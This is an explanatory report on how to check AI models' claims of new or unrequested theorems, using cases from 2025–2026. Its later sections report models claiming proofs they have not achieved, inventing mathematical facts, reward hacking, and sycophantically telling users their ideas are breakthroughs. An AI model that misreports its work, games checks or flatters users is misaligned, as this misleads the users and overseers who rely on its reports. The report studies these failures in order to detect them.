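# Checking AI Models' Reports of Unrequested Theorems and Proofs, and What They Show About Capability

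## What a model's report of a new theorem consists of

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text to write more of it. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), a paper on publishing norms for mathematics, says that beginning in late 2025 these models became much better at proving or disproving conjectures outright. They sometimes report theorems that nobody asked for. A theorem may appear halfway through a proof of something else, or a chatbot may write, in the middle of a conversation, that it has settled a famous problem. Whoever receives such a report has to decide whether the theorem is true, whether it is new, and how much it shows about what the model can do.

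### Conjectures, proofs and counterexamples

In graph theory, a graph is a set of points called vertices, with lines called edges joining some pairs of them. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that end there. For example, if a graph has vertices A, B, C and D and edges AB, BC, CA and CD, the degrees are 2, 2, 3 and 1, which sum to 8, twice the number of edges.

The same is true of every graph. Each edge has two ends, and each end adds one to the degree of some vertex, so the degrees sum to twice the number of edges, which is even. That argument is a proof because it covers all graphs, including those nobody has drawn. A statement with a proof is a theorem, and mathematicians call it a lemma when they mainly use it to prove something else. This one shows, for instance, that seven people at a party cannot each shake hands with exactly three of the others, because seven threes make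 21, which is odd.

A conjecture is a proposed statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Suppose someone sees that every vertex of a triangle, a square and a pentagon has degree 2, and conjectures that any finite graph with this property is a single closed loop. This holds for every graph with up to five vertices. It fails at six, because two separate triangles also give every vertex degree 2. That pair of triangles is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes a conjecture. Anyone can check it by counting, whereas checking a proof means following the whole argument.

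Serious open problems can be nearly as short to state. The cycle double cover conjecture says that every graph with no bridge has a collection of loops that together run along each edge exactly twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal cuts a connected piece of the graph in two. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the conjecture in July 2026, after mathematicians had worked on it for more than half a century.

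### Lean, and the words for models

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Such software is called a proof assistant; Isabelle is another example. Lean users draw on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems already written in the language, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects the finished proof. Epoch AI, a research group that uses Lean to test models on open problems, says the result can be trusted as long as the problem statement is formalized correctly. Lean only checks that the proof establishes the statement written in the file, so a human reader has to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians have been arguing about.

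A training run is the long computation that produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using text and practice problems. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and a later checkpoint may solve problems that an earlier one could not. A prompt is the text someone gives the finished model to work from. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, so it can execute code, read files, check the results and try again, possibly for hours, without further instructions from a person.

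Agents can also divide a job among themselves. Anthropic used 60 subagents of its model Claude on one problem about the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked arguments, and two helped to write the paper. "The model did it" can therefore refer to the combined work of many agents rather than a single answer in a chat window.

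### AI mathematics by December 2026

In February 2026 the First Proof project released ten research-level questions whose answers experts had found but not yet published. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* describes many of the resulting solutions as unsatisfying or defective. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that more than half the problems were solved, with varying amounts of human help. Both can be true, since several groups entered and a problem needs only one good solution.

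On May 20 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, in more than 700 papers. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

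Models do sometimes prove new theorems, so a report of one can't be dismissed as impossible, but they fail too often for it to be accepted without checking. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a yield of roughly 9%, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company did not say which problems its agents failed to solve. In May a Google DeepMind team reported that its most capable agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Yields are higher on easier problems. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, ran general-purpose models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences and resolved 147 at $50 per attempt, but adds that most of these had probably received little attention before.

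A failed attempt can also look like a valid proof. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at UCLA, used ChatGPT on a 42-year-old question about an optimization method. It kept returning incorrect proofs whose early steps were often right and useful. Someone less able to find the errors could have accepted the first proof and announced a theorem. Ryu checked each answer, kept the sound parts and fed them back, and had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days.

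### Five claims in one sentence

"The model solved an open conjecture without being asked" packs together five claims, and a different check answers each.

| Claim | What answers it |
|---|---|
| An artefact exists: a graph, a written proof, a Lean file | Opening it and seeing that nothing is missing |
| The artefact is correct | Computation for a counterexample, expert reading for a prose proof, Lean for a Lean file |
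| It settles the conjecture named in the report | Comparing the exact statement, definitions included, with the published conjecture |
| The result is new | A search of the literature, and questions to specialists |
| The model did it unaided | The prompts, the logs, and what the model had read beforehand |

Whether each artefact exists needs checking, because large projects are often released in pieces. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026). Sources differ on how many of OpenAI's October results have Lean files. Hindustan Times gives 127 problems out of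 372, while Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, which would be about 156. By either count, most of the results had only a prose paper.

How long it takes to establish correctness depends heavily on the kind of artefact. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. On July 20, 2026, Alpöge announced an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, crediting Claude with work leading to it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the same day, independently checks the counterexample in Isabelle. Long prose proofs take longer to check and need repairs more often. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues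 counted three proofs withdrawn and 14 others repaired, though they regard repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

A correct proof may prove a different statement from the one claimed. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes how this can happen. A model writes a prose proof and a Lean-style version of it, and the proof assistant accepts the code because its conclusion follows from its premises, but those premises differ from the ones in the prose. The paper's remedy is to have a person compare the premises and the conclusion in the two versions. A milder form of the problem arises when "solved" includes special cases. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of its 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions, the yield from 4,000 problems drops from 9% to about 6%.

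A correct proof may not be new. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved autonomously and before any human. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the problem himself. The mistake was easy to make because the site had listed the problem as open. Partial novelty is harder to judge. The mathematician Wood, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, found very similar ideas in earlier literature that the AI-written work had not credited.

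The last word, "unaided", is the loosest. Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. The wording supplied no mathematics, but the model might not have found a proof without it. A model can also get help from what it reads. According to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026), when Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, it started from an idea in an OpenAI manuscript on a weaker problem, which it had read nine days before the proof was complete. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that a single agent working from a single prompt generated almost all of its October results.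 Outsiders could check this only for the ten results whose prompts Leech and colleagues found published.

The answers can differ within a single case, as they do for the Riemann proof. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean specialists compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the statement matched the original hypothesis, and found no extra assumptions. Those checks cover the artefact, its correctness and the named conjecture. But Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem before Claude, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me". A person and a model therefore proved the hypothesis together, which is a lesser achievement for the model than proving it alone, but still an extraordinary one.

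### Three meanings of "unrequested"

A result is unrequested in the most literal sense when it is a by-product of a task that somebody did request. The zeta-function work by Claude's 60 subagents began as an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. That attempt failed, and Anthropic calls the theorem that came out of it an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. It also says that Claude was sceptical of the finding at first and reached the final result after some encouraging prompts, so a model can have human help in reaching a result that nobody requested. A by-product may also go unannounced. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes how two outside researchers noticed a lower bound on the size of Boolean circuits in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication.

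Sometimes a model's by-product is a pattern that people later develop into a theorem. In October 2025 five mathematicians used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes computer programs and improves them by a kind of artificial evolution, to search for pairs of card shuffles with a large value of a quantity called the d-invariant. It generated a program of about 50 lines. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, saw that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. Studying those cases, the group found that the shuffles lying between such a pair formed a hypercube, the higher-dimensional relative of a cube. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine. AlphaEvolve supplied the pattern and people recognised what it was, so saying that the model discovered the hypercubes gives it a little too much credit.

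"Unrequested" can also mean that a person asked for mathematics but let the model choose the problem. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), an agent receives one published paper and, with nobody to answer questions, must write a conjecture of at most 300 words and a case for it of at most 1,500. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a more constrained setup, in which software extracts open questions from research papers and searches for proofs without a person guiding each search, and people review the results at the end. When the same system writes both the statement and the proof, a match between them means little, and most of the doubt is about whether the statement is new and whether it matters.

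In the remaining sense, a report is a claim that the model volunteers in conversation. A user talks through an idea, and the chatbot replies that it amounts to a proof of a well-known conjecture. The chatbot may have produced nothing besides this reply, and the user may be unable to judge it. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, sees something similar even when users do ask for a proof. People without the background to verify the output have a model write the proof, check it and draft the paper, and then post 100 to 200 pages that, Bloom says, "no human has read".

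## Finding results that nobody asked for

The clearest documented case of an unrequested theorem is in "The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths," a paper OpenAI posted to its public mathematics repository on November 24, 2026. The paper, written by an unnamed internal model, settles how fast large matrices can be multiplied. Partway through, it also proves that a logic circuit that checks a list for repeats must grow faster than the list. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem needs, had wanted a bound of this kind since the early 1970s, but OpenAI did not announce this one. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the paper, and New Scientist reported their discovery on December 4.

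### The theorem OpenAI wanted

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each one takes n multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.807. For n = 1,024, that means roughly 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

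The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest power of n that the number of steps in any method for multiplying two n × n matrices can approach. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered the best known upper bound on ω to about 2.371, and in October 2026 OpenAI's model lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. The known lower bound remained 2, because the product has n² entries to fill in.

OpenAI then had the model work on raising the lower bound. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the model had been on this problem since the October release. The November paper gives ω as exactly 9/4. It also gives a bound for each n × n matrix size from 2 × 2 upwards: a circuit needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. At n = 1,024, that is about 3 million.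 Up to n = 16, the formula gives no more than n², so it adds something new only for larger matrices.

### Lists and circuits

Element distinctness is the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. The answer for 3, 7, 1, 9 is yes, and for 3, 7, 3, 9 it is no. The usual version has n items, each from a range whose size is a fixed power of n, so writing one down takes about log n bits. The whole list therefore takes about n log n bits, as *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model* (2026) notes. We call this number N.

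A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one, and the circuit's size is the number of gates. If the list has two items of one bit each, one gate solves the problem by outputting 1 when its inputs differ.

Longer lists need more gates. A circuit needs at least N − 1 gates, because it has to read all N bits and each gate merges at most two signals into one. About n(log n)² gates are enough, because a circuit can sort the list and then compare each item with its neighbour. The best sorting networks use about n log n comparisons, and each comparison takes about log n gates. In terms of N, the number of gates needed lies between N and N log N, up to constant factors.

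The new theorem raises the lower end of that range. Fakti.bg gives the bound as $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some positive constant a, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, adds that n is the size of the list. Anyone repeating the theorem needs to know whether "size" means items or bits. If n counts items, the list has about n log n bits, so the bound beats the trivial one only when a is greater than 1, whereas any positive a is enough if n counts bits. Zamir and Williams describe the bound as growing faster than the input, so either n counts bits or a is greater than 1, but the press accounts don't say which.

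### Why earlier bounds were linear

Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that almost all Boolean functions need circuits of exponential size, because there are far more functions than small circuits. The argument doesn't identify a single hard function, though. For functions that someone could actually write down, progress was very slow: 2.5n gates in 1977, 3n in 1984 and 3.1n in 2022. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) cites a recent preprint by Mishra and Santhanam that reaches 3.5n. (In these bounds n is the number of input bits, and all of them leave out lower-order terms.)

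The reason lies in the method. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026), in *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds*, call gate elimination the only known way to prove such bounds against unrestricted circuits. It starts by fixing one input bit, say to 0. An AND gate that reads this bit now always outputs 0, so it can go, and the gates after it become simpler too. Suppose one can show that at least three gates always disappear, and that what remains is a function of the same hard kind with one input fewer. Writing s(n) for the smallest possible size, this gives

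s(n) ≥ s(n − 1) + 3,

and repeating the step accounts for about 3n gates. With a constant gain at each step, the total can only be a constant times n. A superlinear bound would need the gain to keep growing with n, and nobody had managed that.

The limit was still in place in autumn 2026. *Short Point Lists*, from October, describes a superlinear bound as out of reach even for circuits of logarithmic depth, in which every path from input to output is short. *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026), which appeared in the same month as OpenAI's paper, gives a bound of about 2.43n for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Compared with these results, an improvement of even a small power of a logarithm is a large advance.

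The result is interesting partly because of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proof that some easily checked problem needs circuits larger than any polynomial would show that the answer is no. The new bound is far weaker, at less than N², and it concerns element distinctness, an easy problem that sorting solves. Williams is excited by the method, "a completely new framework" for thinking about the limits of computation, according to Infobae. Zamir suggested that a 1% chance of someone eventually resolving P versus NP might now be 5%, and thinks the circuit bound could matter more than the matrix theorem. These are first impressions from well-placed people, who spoke within days of finding the result and did not yet understand how the proof works.

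### The circuit bound inside the matrix proof

The matrix proof works by contradiction. Kasanmascheff's outline runs roughly as follows:

1. Build a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours, and make many copies of it for many independent lists.
2. Assume that ω is below 9/4. Fast matrix multiplication would then supply algebraic identities for compressing the many networks into one, in which the lists share table lookups and the wires meet at fewer junctions.
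3. Count the junctions and wires, with each junction handling at most three bits. Repeating the compression makes the count smaller and smaller.
4. At some point the count drops below the minimum that the paper proves for this kind of list checking. No such network can exist, so the assumption was false.

The last step needs the element distinctness bound. Without it, the argument would show only that fast matrix multiplication leads to surprisingly small list-checking circuits, which is not a contradiction. A linear bound would probably not have been enough, because the sorting network starts only a logarithmic factor above linear and the compression might have stopped before reaching linear size. The three-bit limit also suggests why the result carries over to ordinary circuits, since a two-input gate handles exactly three bits, two inputs and one output.

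According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*, some of the groundwork is in a separate OpenAI paper on the geometry of tensors, the arrays of numbers that encode operations such as matrix multiplication. Anyone reading the full proof has to read that paper too.

### What Lean has checked and what rests on reading

OpenAI released a Lean proof with the paper, but the proof doesn't cover the whole paper. Sources also disagree about whether it covers circuits that use division. Kasanmascheff writes that the formal result holds even for these circuits, while Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* cites documentation that limits it to circuits without division. The version without division is not in dispute, because three proof checkers accepted it in an AI-assisted audit organised by Carlos Toledo.

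| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| ω = 9/4 for circuits without division | Lean, and the three checkers in Toledo's audit |
| ω = 9/4 with division allowed | Lean according to Kasanmascheff; only the prose proof according to Mediafax |
| At least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions at every size | The prose proof; OpenAI's Lean release lists this bound as unformalized |
| Superlinear circuits for element distinctness | The prose proof, and Zamir's judgement that little is missing from the Lean version |

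Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems such as the real numbers, so the disagreement over division matters less than it might seem. The Lean proof also rules out a claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, who argued in a preprint posted in September that ω equals 2. Sun's construction must therefore contain an error.

Lean has checked most of the difficult argument for the circuit bound, but readers still have to judge the last part themselves. The bound therefore has better support than one with an ordinary unreviewed proof. Zamir was confident that it is correct and said that extending the Lean check to cover it would take only a little more mathematics. Fakti.bg reports that a separate preprint from December 4 states the superlinear bound on its own, so specialists can examine that claim separately.

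### Ten days in plain view

According to Infobae, the bound appears in the paper's abstract, in an explanation that a smaller exponent would violate a limit for element distinctness. Faisal writes that OpenAI had not flagged the lemma anywhere in the paper. The two accounts could both be correct if OpenAI used the bound in the abstract without calling it new.

Non-specialist readers had little reason to question this step. On November 25 the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) described the contradiction correctly but called the list-checking limit "known". The mistake is easy to make because textbooks do contain an n log n lower bound for element distinctness. That bound applies to algorithms that compare numbers or do arithmetic on them, not to Boolean circuits. The paper is also 111 pages long, and Zamir called it "poorly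 written, long and obfuscated". OpenAI calls the collection "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*.

There is little evidence for Faisal's conclusions that the model missed the significance of its own result and that nobody at OpenAI noticed it. A paper written to answer a question about matrices would naturally lead with matrices, even if the model had recognized that the circuit bound was important. Zamir said only that it was unclear whether anyone had reviewed the paper before publication, and OpenAI did not answer New Scientist's questions. The published text did not highlight the bound, which is the opposite failure to chatbots announcing false breakthroughs to their users. A lemma may therefore be important even if the model doesn't say so.

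### When the model picks the problem

In July 2026 Matty Hempstead, an Australian computer science graduate, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Pro a link to a web page of graph theory conjectures and took a nap. Zucker's *You Should Do a Breakthrough* reproduces the whole prompt: the link, the instruction "pick a conjecture that still isnt solved and solve it by finding a counterexample", and a good-luck wish. The model returned a counterexample to Conjecture 91 on the list, which had been open for about 22 years and which Hempstead had never heard of.

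The list is *Written on the Wall II*, or WOWII, which the mathematician Ermelinda DeLaViña compiled from the output of the program Graffiti.pc. Graffiti.pc is a descendant of Graffiti, a conjecture-making program that Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s. The conjectures are typically inequalities between quantities computed from a graph, such as its largest degree or the length of its longest path.

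Hempstead's prompt constrained the model more than the story suggests. It specified the field, listed candidate conjectures, and asked for a counterexample, so only the false conjectures on the list could work. The model chose the conjecture and found the graph. Hempstead had therefore asked for this kind of result, but not for this particular one.

In another case from the same week, Dmitry Rybin, who had recently finished a PhD, asked GPT-5.6 Pro for a counterexample to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which concerns the cost of sending goods through a network when each shipment has to follow a single route. Rybin sent four messages, and the last three mostly told the model to keep going until it had a complete answer. None of them contained a mathematical idea. But Rybin chose the problem and refused to settle for partial results, whereas Hempstead left both decisions to the model.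 OpenAI's October release is closer to Rybin's case because the company chose the problems. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the prompt told the model to resolve each one even if it was open.

A success is harder to interpret when the model chooses the problem, because it can skip difficult conjectures and pick an easy one. Conjecture 91 had been on a web page for 22 years, but that doesn't show how hard anyone had tried to refute it. A program can generate conjectures faster than people can study them, so some may have received almost no attention. Zucker doesn't say how many entries the model tried before it reached number 91. His account also doesn't show how many other people sent similar prompts and got nothing, and people rarely post about those attempts.

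A model might also produce theorems or Lean code during training, in response to an exercise that called for something else. There are no publicly documented cases, but this is weak evidence that it never happens, because developers publish very little of what their models write in training. Anyone who reports a case should supply the checkpoint, the unedited output and the exercise, which others need in order to tell whether the result was unrequested.

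### A procedure for finding unnoticed theorems

Zamir and Williams found the circuit bound because they read the right paper and knew the field. Few of the papers in OpenAI's October release will get readers like that by chance. A more systematic search could go like this:

1. Write down what the person or company asked for, using the prompt if it is public and the announcement if it isn't. For the matrix paper this is a lower bound on ω. Everything else that the paper proves is a candidate.
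2. Extract every theorem, lemma and corollary, including those in companion papers. Add any sentence that calls a fact "known" without citing a source. If there is a Lean file, a script can list the exact statement of each lemma in it.
3. Separate the statements that stand on their own from those that depend on a temporary assumption. In a proof by contradiction, anything derived from the false assumption is worthless outside the proof. The fact that it collides with has to be true unconditionally, which makes it the best place to look.
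4. Restate each remaining lemma in the standard terms of its own field, with the problem, the model of computation and the bound. "Junctions and wires" becomes circuit size, and n becomes either items or bits.
5. Compare the restated lemma with the best published result for the same problem under the same rules, and with lists of open problems. The n log n bound for algorithms that compare numbers would be the wrong comparison for element distinctness, while the 3.5n record for circuits is the right one.
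6. Send whatever survives to a specialist in the lemma's field, which may not be the field of the paper. An expert on fast matrix algorithms might pass over a circuit bound that a circuit theorist would recognise at once.

A language model can do much of the extraction and restating, and a first pass at the comparison. It makes sense to set the filter loosely and spot-check a sample of what the model discards, because a specialist can quickly dismiss a routine lemma it flags, but a real discovery it discards may never get a second look.

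The message to the specialist should be short. A circuit theorist can answer "Does anyone have a superlinear lower bound for element distinctness on general Boolean circuits?" in a few seconds, and in November 2026 the answer would have been no. The same theorist would probably not have answered a request to read 111 pages and report anything interesting.

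## Weighing the model's own word

OpenAI published the circuit bound without announcing it. In many other reports, a model announces a theorem before anyone knows whether there is one. A self-report is anything a model writes about its own output, such as "I have proved this conjecture". That sentence reads the same whether the proof is sound, broken or missing, so its value as evidence depends on how often the model writes it after failing. In measurements from 2026, models claimed success after failing anywhere from less than a third of the time to nearly always, depending on the model and how people asked.

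### How often claimed solutions are wrong

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of one such test in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's Erdős website then listed as open. Aletheia checks its own answers before presenting them, and 212 passed. Mathematicians then graded those answers, finding 12 too ambiguous to judge and reaching a verdict on the other 200.

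| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct in the intended sense | 13 | 6.5% |

Fewer than a third of the answers were correct in any sense, even though Aletheia had already discarded 488 that failed its own check. Most of the correct ones relied on an error in the wording or a different convention for a technical term, and they were often trivial. Of the 13 that answered the intended question, eight were for problems already solved in the literature. That left five apparently new results, three of which solved only part of a problem. A later survey, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), credits Aletheia with four.

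Newer systems do better, at least on problems that people have already solved. In the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, the organisers found that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, of which two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In the June round, the ProofCouncil system submitted nine proofs, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). Referees accepted six with at most minor revisions, asked for major revisions to one and rejected two. In the October round, ProofCouncil got nine of ten right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven, while every submission from a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, contained major errors, according to First Proof (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October rounds, because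 both the problems and the scoring changed. The October problems had known proofs of at most 12 pages, so a model's chance of success was much higher than on a typical open conjecture.

No comparable expert grading exists for a random sample of open conjectures. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They drew 200 conjectures from recent papers and gave each to up to three OpenAI models in turn, moving to a stronger model when the last one failed. The models claimed to settle 125, with 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each claim and accepted 84%, so roughly 20 claims failed even though the reviewer was likely to miss the same errors as the solver. The other 105 are candidates, and Jenne and colleagues caution against reading these figures as rates of newly solved problems.

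False claims are easier to count when the testers know in advance that no proof can exist. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that takes a result from the abstract of a recent paper, alters it to make it false, and asks a model to prove the altered version. The model passes if it identifies the statement as false or says that it cannot prove it, and fails if it claims a proof. GPT-5.5 scored 72%, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. All four models have since been superseded, and the gap between the two OpenAI versions shows how quickly such scores can go out of date.

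A false proof often contains invented mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes an exercise about minimum spanning trees, which are the sets of edges that connect all the vertices of a graph with the least total weight. Half of the theorem in the exercise was false, and several models made up facts about graphs to prove it. GPT-5 Pro noticed that the statement was false but then "proved" a different false statement.

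### Cheating, and claims that people repeat

A false report can be an honest mistake, but training can also encourage cheating. A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published how often AI agents cheated this way in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

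These rates don't measure how often a model's theorems are wrong, since a model that never cheats can still make an error in a long proof. Cheating rates matter more for long projects, where an agent has many opportunities to take a shortcut. Gray Swan's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sets a target very close to 0% for this reason. If an agent cheated at 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

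People can also pass on a model's claims before anyone has finished checking them. Hieu Le Duc and Leo Liberti open *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* with a notice, dated November 2025, that readers should not yet take any of its "proofs" as correct. In the abstract just below it, they credit the method with solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and closing almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. The procedure they describe there ends with a check in Lean, but translating the proofs into Lean was taking longer than they had expected. Their notice is candid, but anyone who copies only the abstract will leave it out. Le Duc and Liberti also believed they were the first to close open conjectures from the mathematical literature in this way, and as support they cited ChatGPT's answer, after 32 seconds,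 that it knew of no earlier case.

### When a claim deserves more weight

A model's claim to have solved a problem is better evidence if the model usually doesn't claim success when it fails. Scientific American reports that a basic language model, given an unsolved problem, will either say that it is too hard or make up a solution. Developers and users can change how often a model does each. Jenne and colleagues told their models that "unresolved" was an acceptable answer and that a proof with a gap was far worse, and in the first pass the model answered "unresolved" for 118 of the 200 conjectures. BrokenArXiv prompts models to prove false statements, which pushes them towards the wrong answer. The two tests use different models and statements, so they don't isolate the effect of the wording, but anyone judging a report should find out whether the prompt left room for the model to report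 failure.

First Proof tried to reward restraint in its October round by giving blank or openly partial answers zero, while a wrong solution could score below zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Siege's proofs were therefore right 60% of the time, but would have been right only 30% of the time if it had also submitted five wrong ones. Restraint made its claims more reliable, though still less reliable than those of GPT-6 Astra, a stronger system that submitted solutions to all ten problems and got seven right.

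Sometimes the most useful part of a model's self-report is where it limits its claim. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, some counterexamples came with a paragraph headed "Scope", in which the model wrote that the object refuted the conjecture exactly as stated and then listed small amendments that would rescue it. This strongly suggests that the conjecture's authors had simply left out a condition. In one case the model itself described its counterexample, a graph with a single vertex, as "literal".

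The precision and length of a model's report are poor guides to whether it has solved a problem or come close. *Viva La Vida* (2026) reproduces a report in which an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro declared its problem resolved, gave the exact value as 3/5, and added that the known bound of 2/3 was loose. Both the value and the remark about the bound were wrong. Jenne and colleagues found that unresolved attempts could read as if the model had almost finished, with a median of five to eight proved statements each. Neither the number of words nor the number of proved statements predicted whether the next model would succeed.

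Asking the same model again can reveal that it is guessing, since guesses tend to vary, but a model with a fixed misconception will give the same wrong answer every time. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) audits eight answers by Gemini to three questions from the first round of First Proof. In all three runs on one question, Gemini answered yes when the correct answer was no, and in both audited runs on another, it answered no when the correct answer was yes.

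### Breakthroughs announced to users

In ordinary conversation, the person who receives the report has often helped to produce it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025 under the name eggsyntax, addresses these users. They typically have no published research in the field and have developed an idea with a chatbot over more than eight exchanges, or with its memory of earlier chats switched on. The idea often combines several fields and uses words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent". The chatbot tells them that the idea is a breakthrough and may praise their brilliance. It may even tell them that their doubts show the idea is valid, which leaves them with no way to find out that it isn't.

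Researchers call this tendency to agree with and flatter users sycophancy, and it also affects proofs. INSAIT's *BrokenMath* describes a 2025 test with 504 false theorems adapted from competition problems. Even GPT-5 produced proofs of some of them. Someone who argues for a pet theory over many messages is accidentally running a similar test, because they are giving the chatbot a false statement that they plainly want to be true.

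The post proposes three checks:

1. Give a written summary to a leading model that has not seen the idea, with memory and personalisation turned off. The suggested prompt asks whether the work is valid and new and whether the mathematics is correct, and it doesn't mention who wrote it, because models tend to validate work that users present as their own. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. Don't take a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.
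2. State a specific, testable hypothesis, publish the prediction in advance, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evidence from the earlier checks, and ask politely for feedback.

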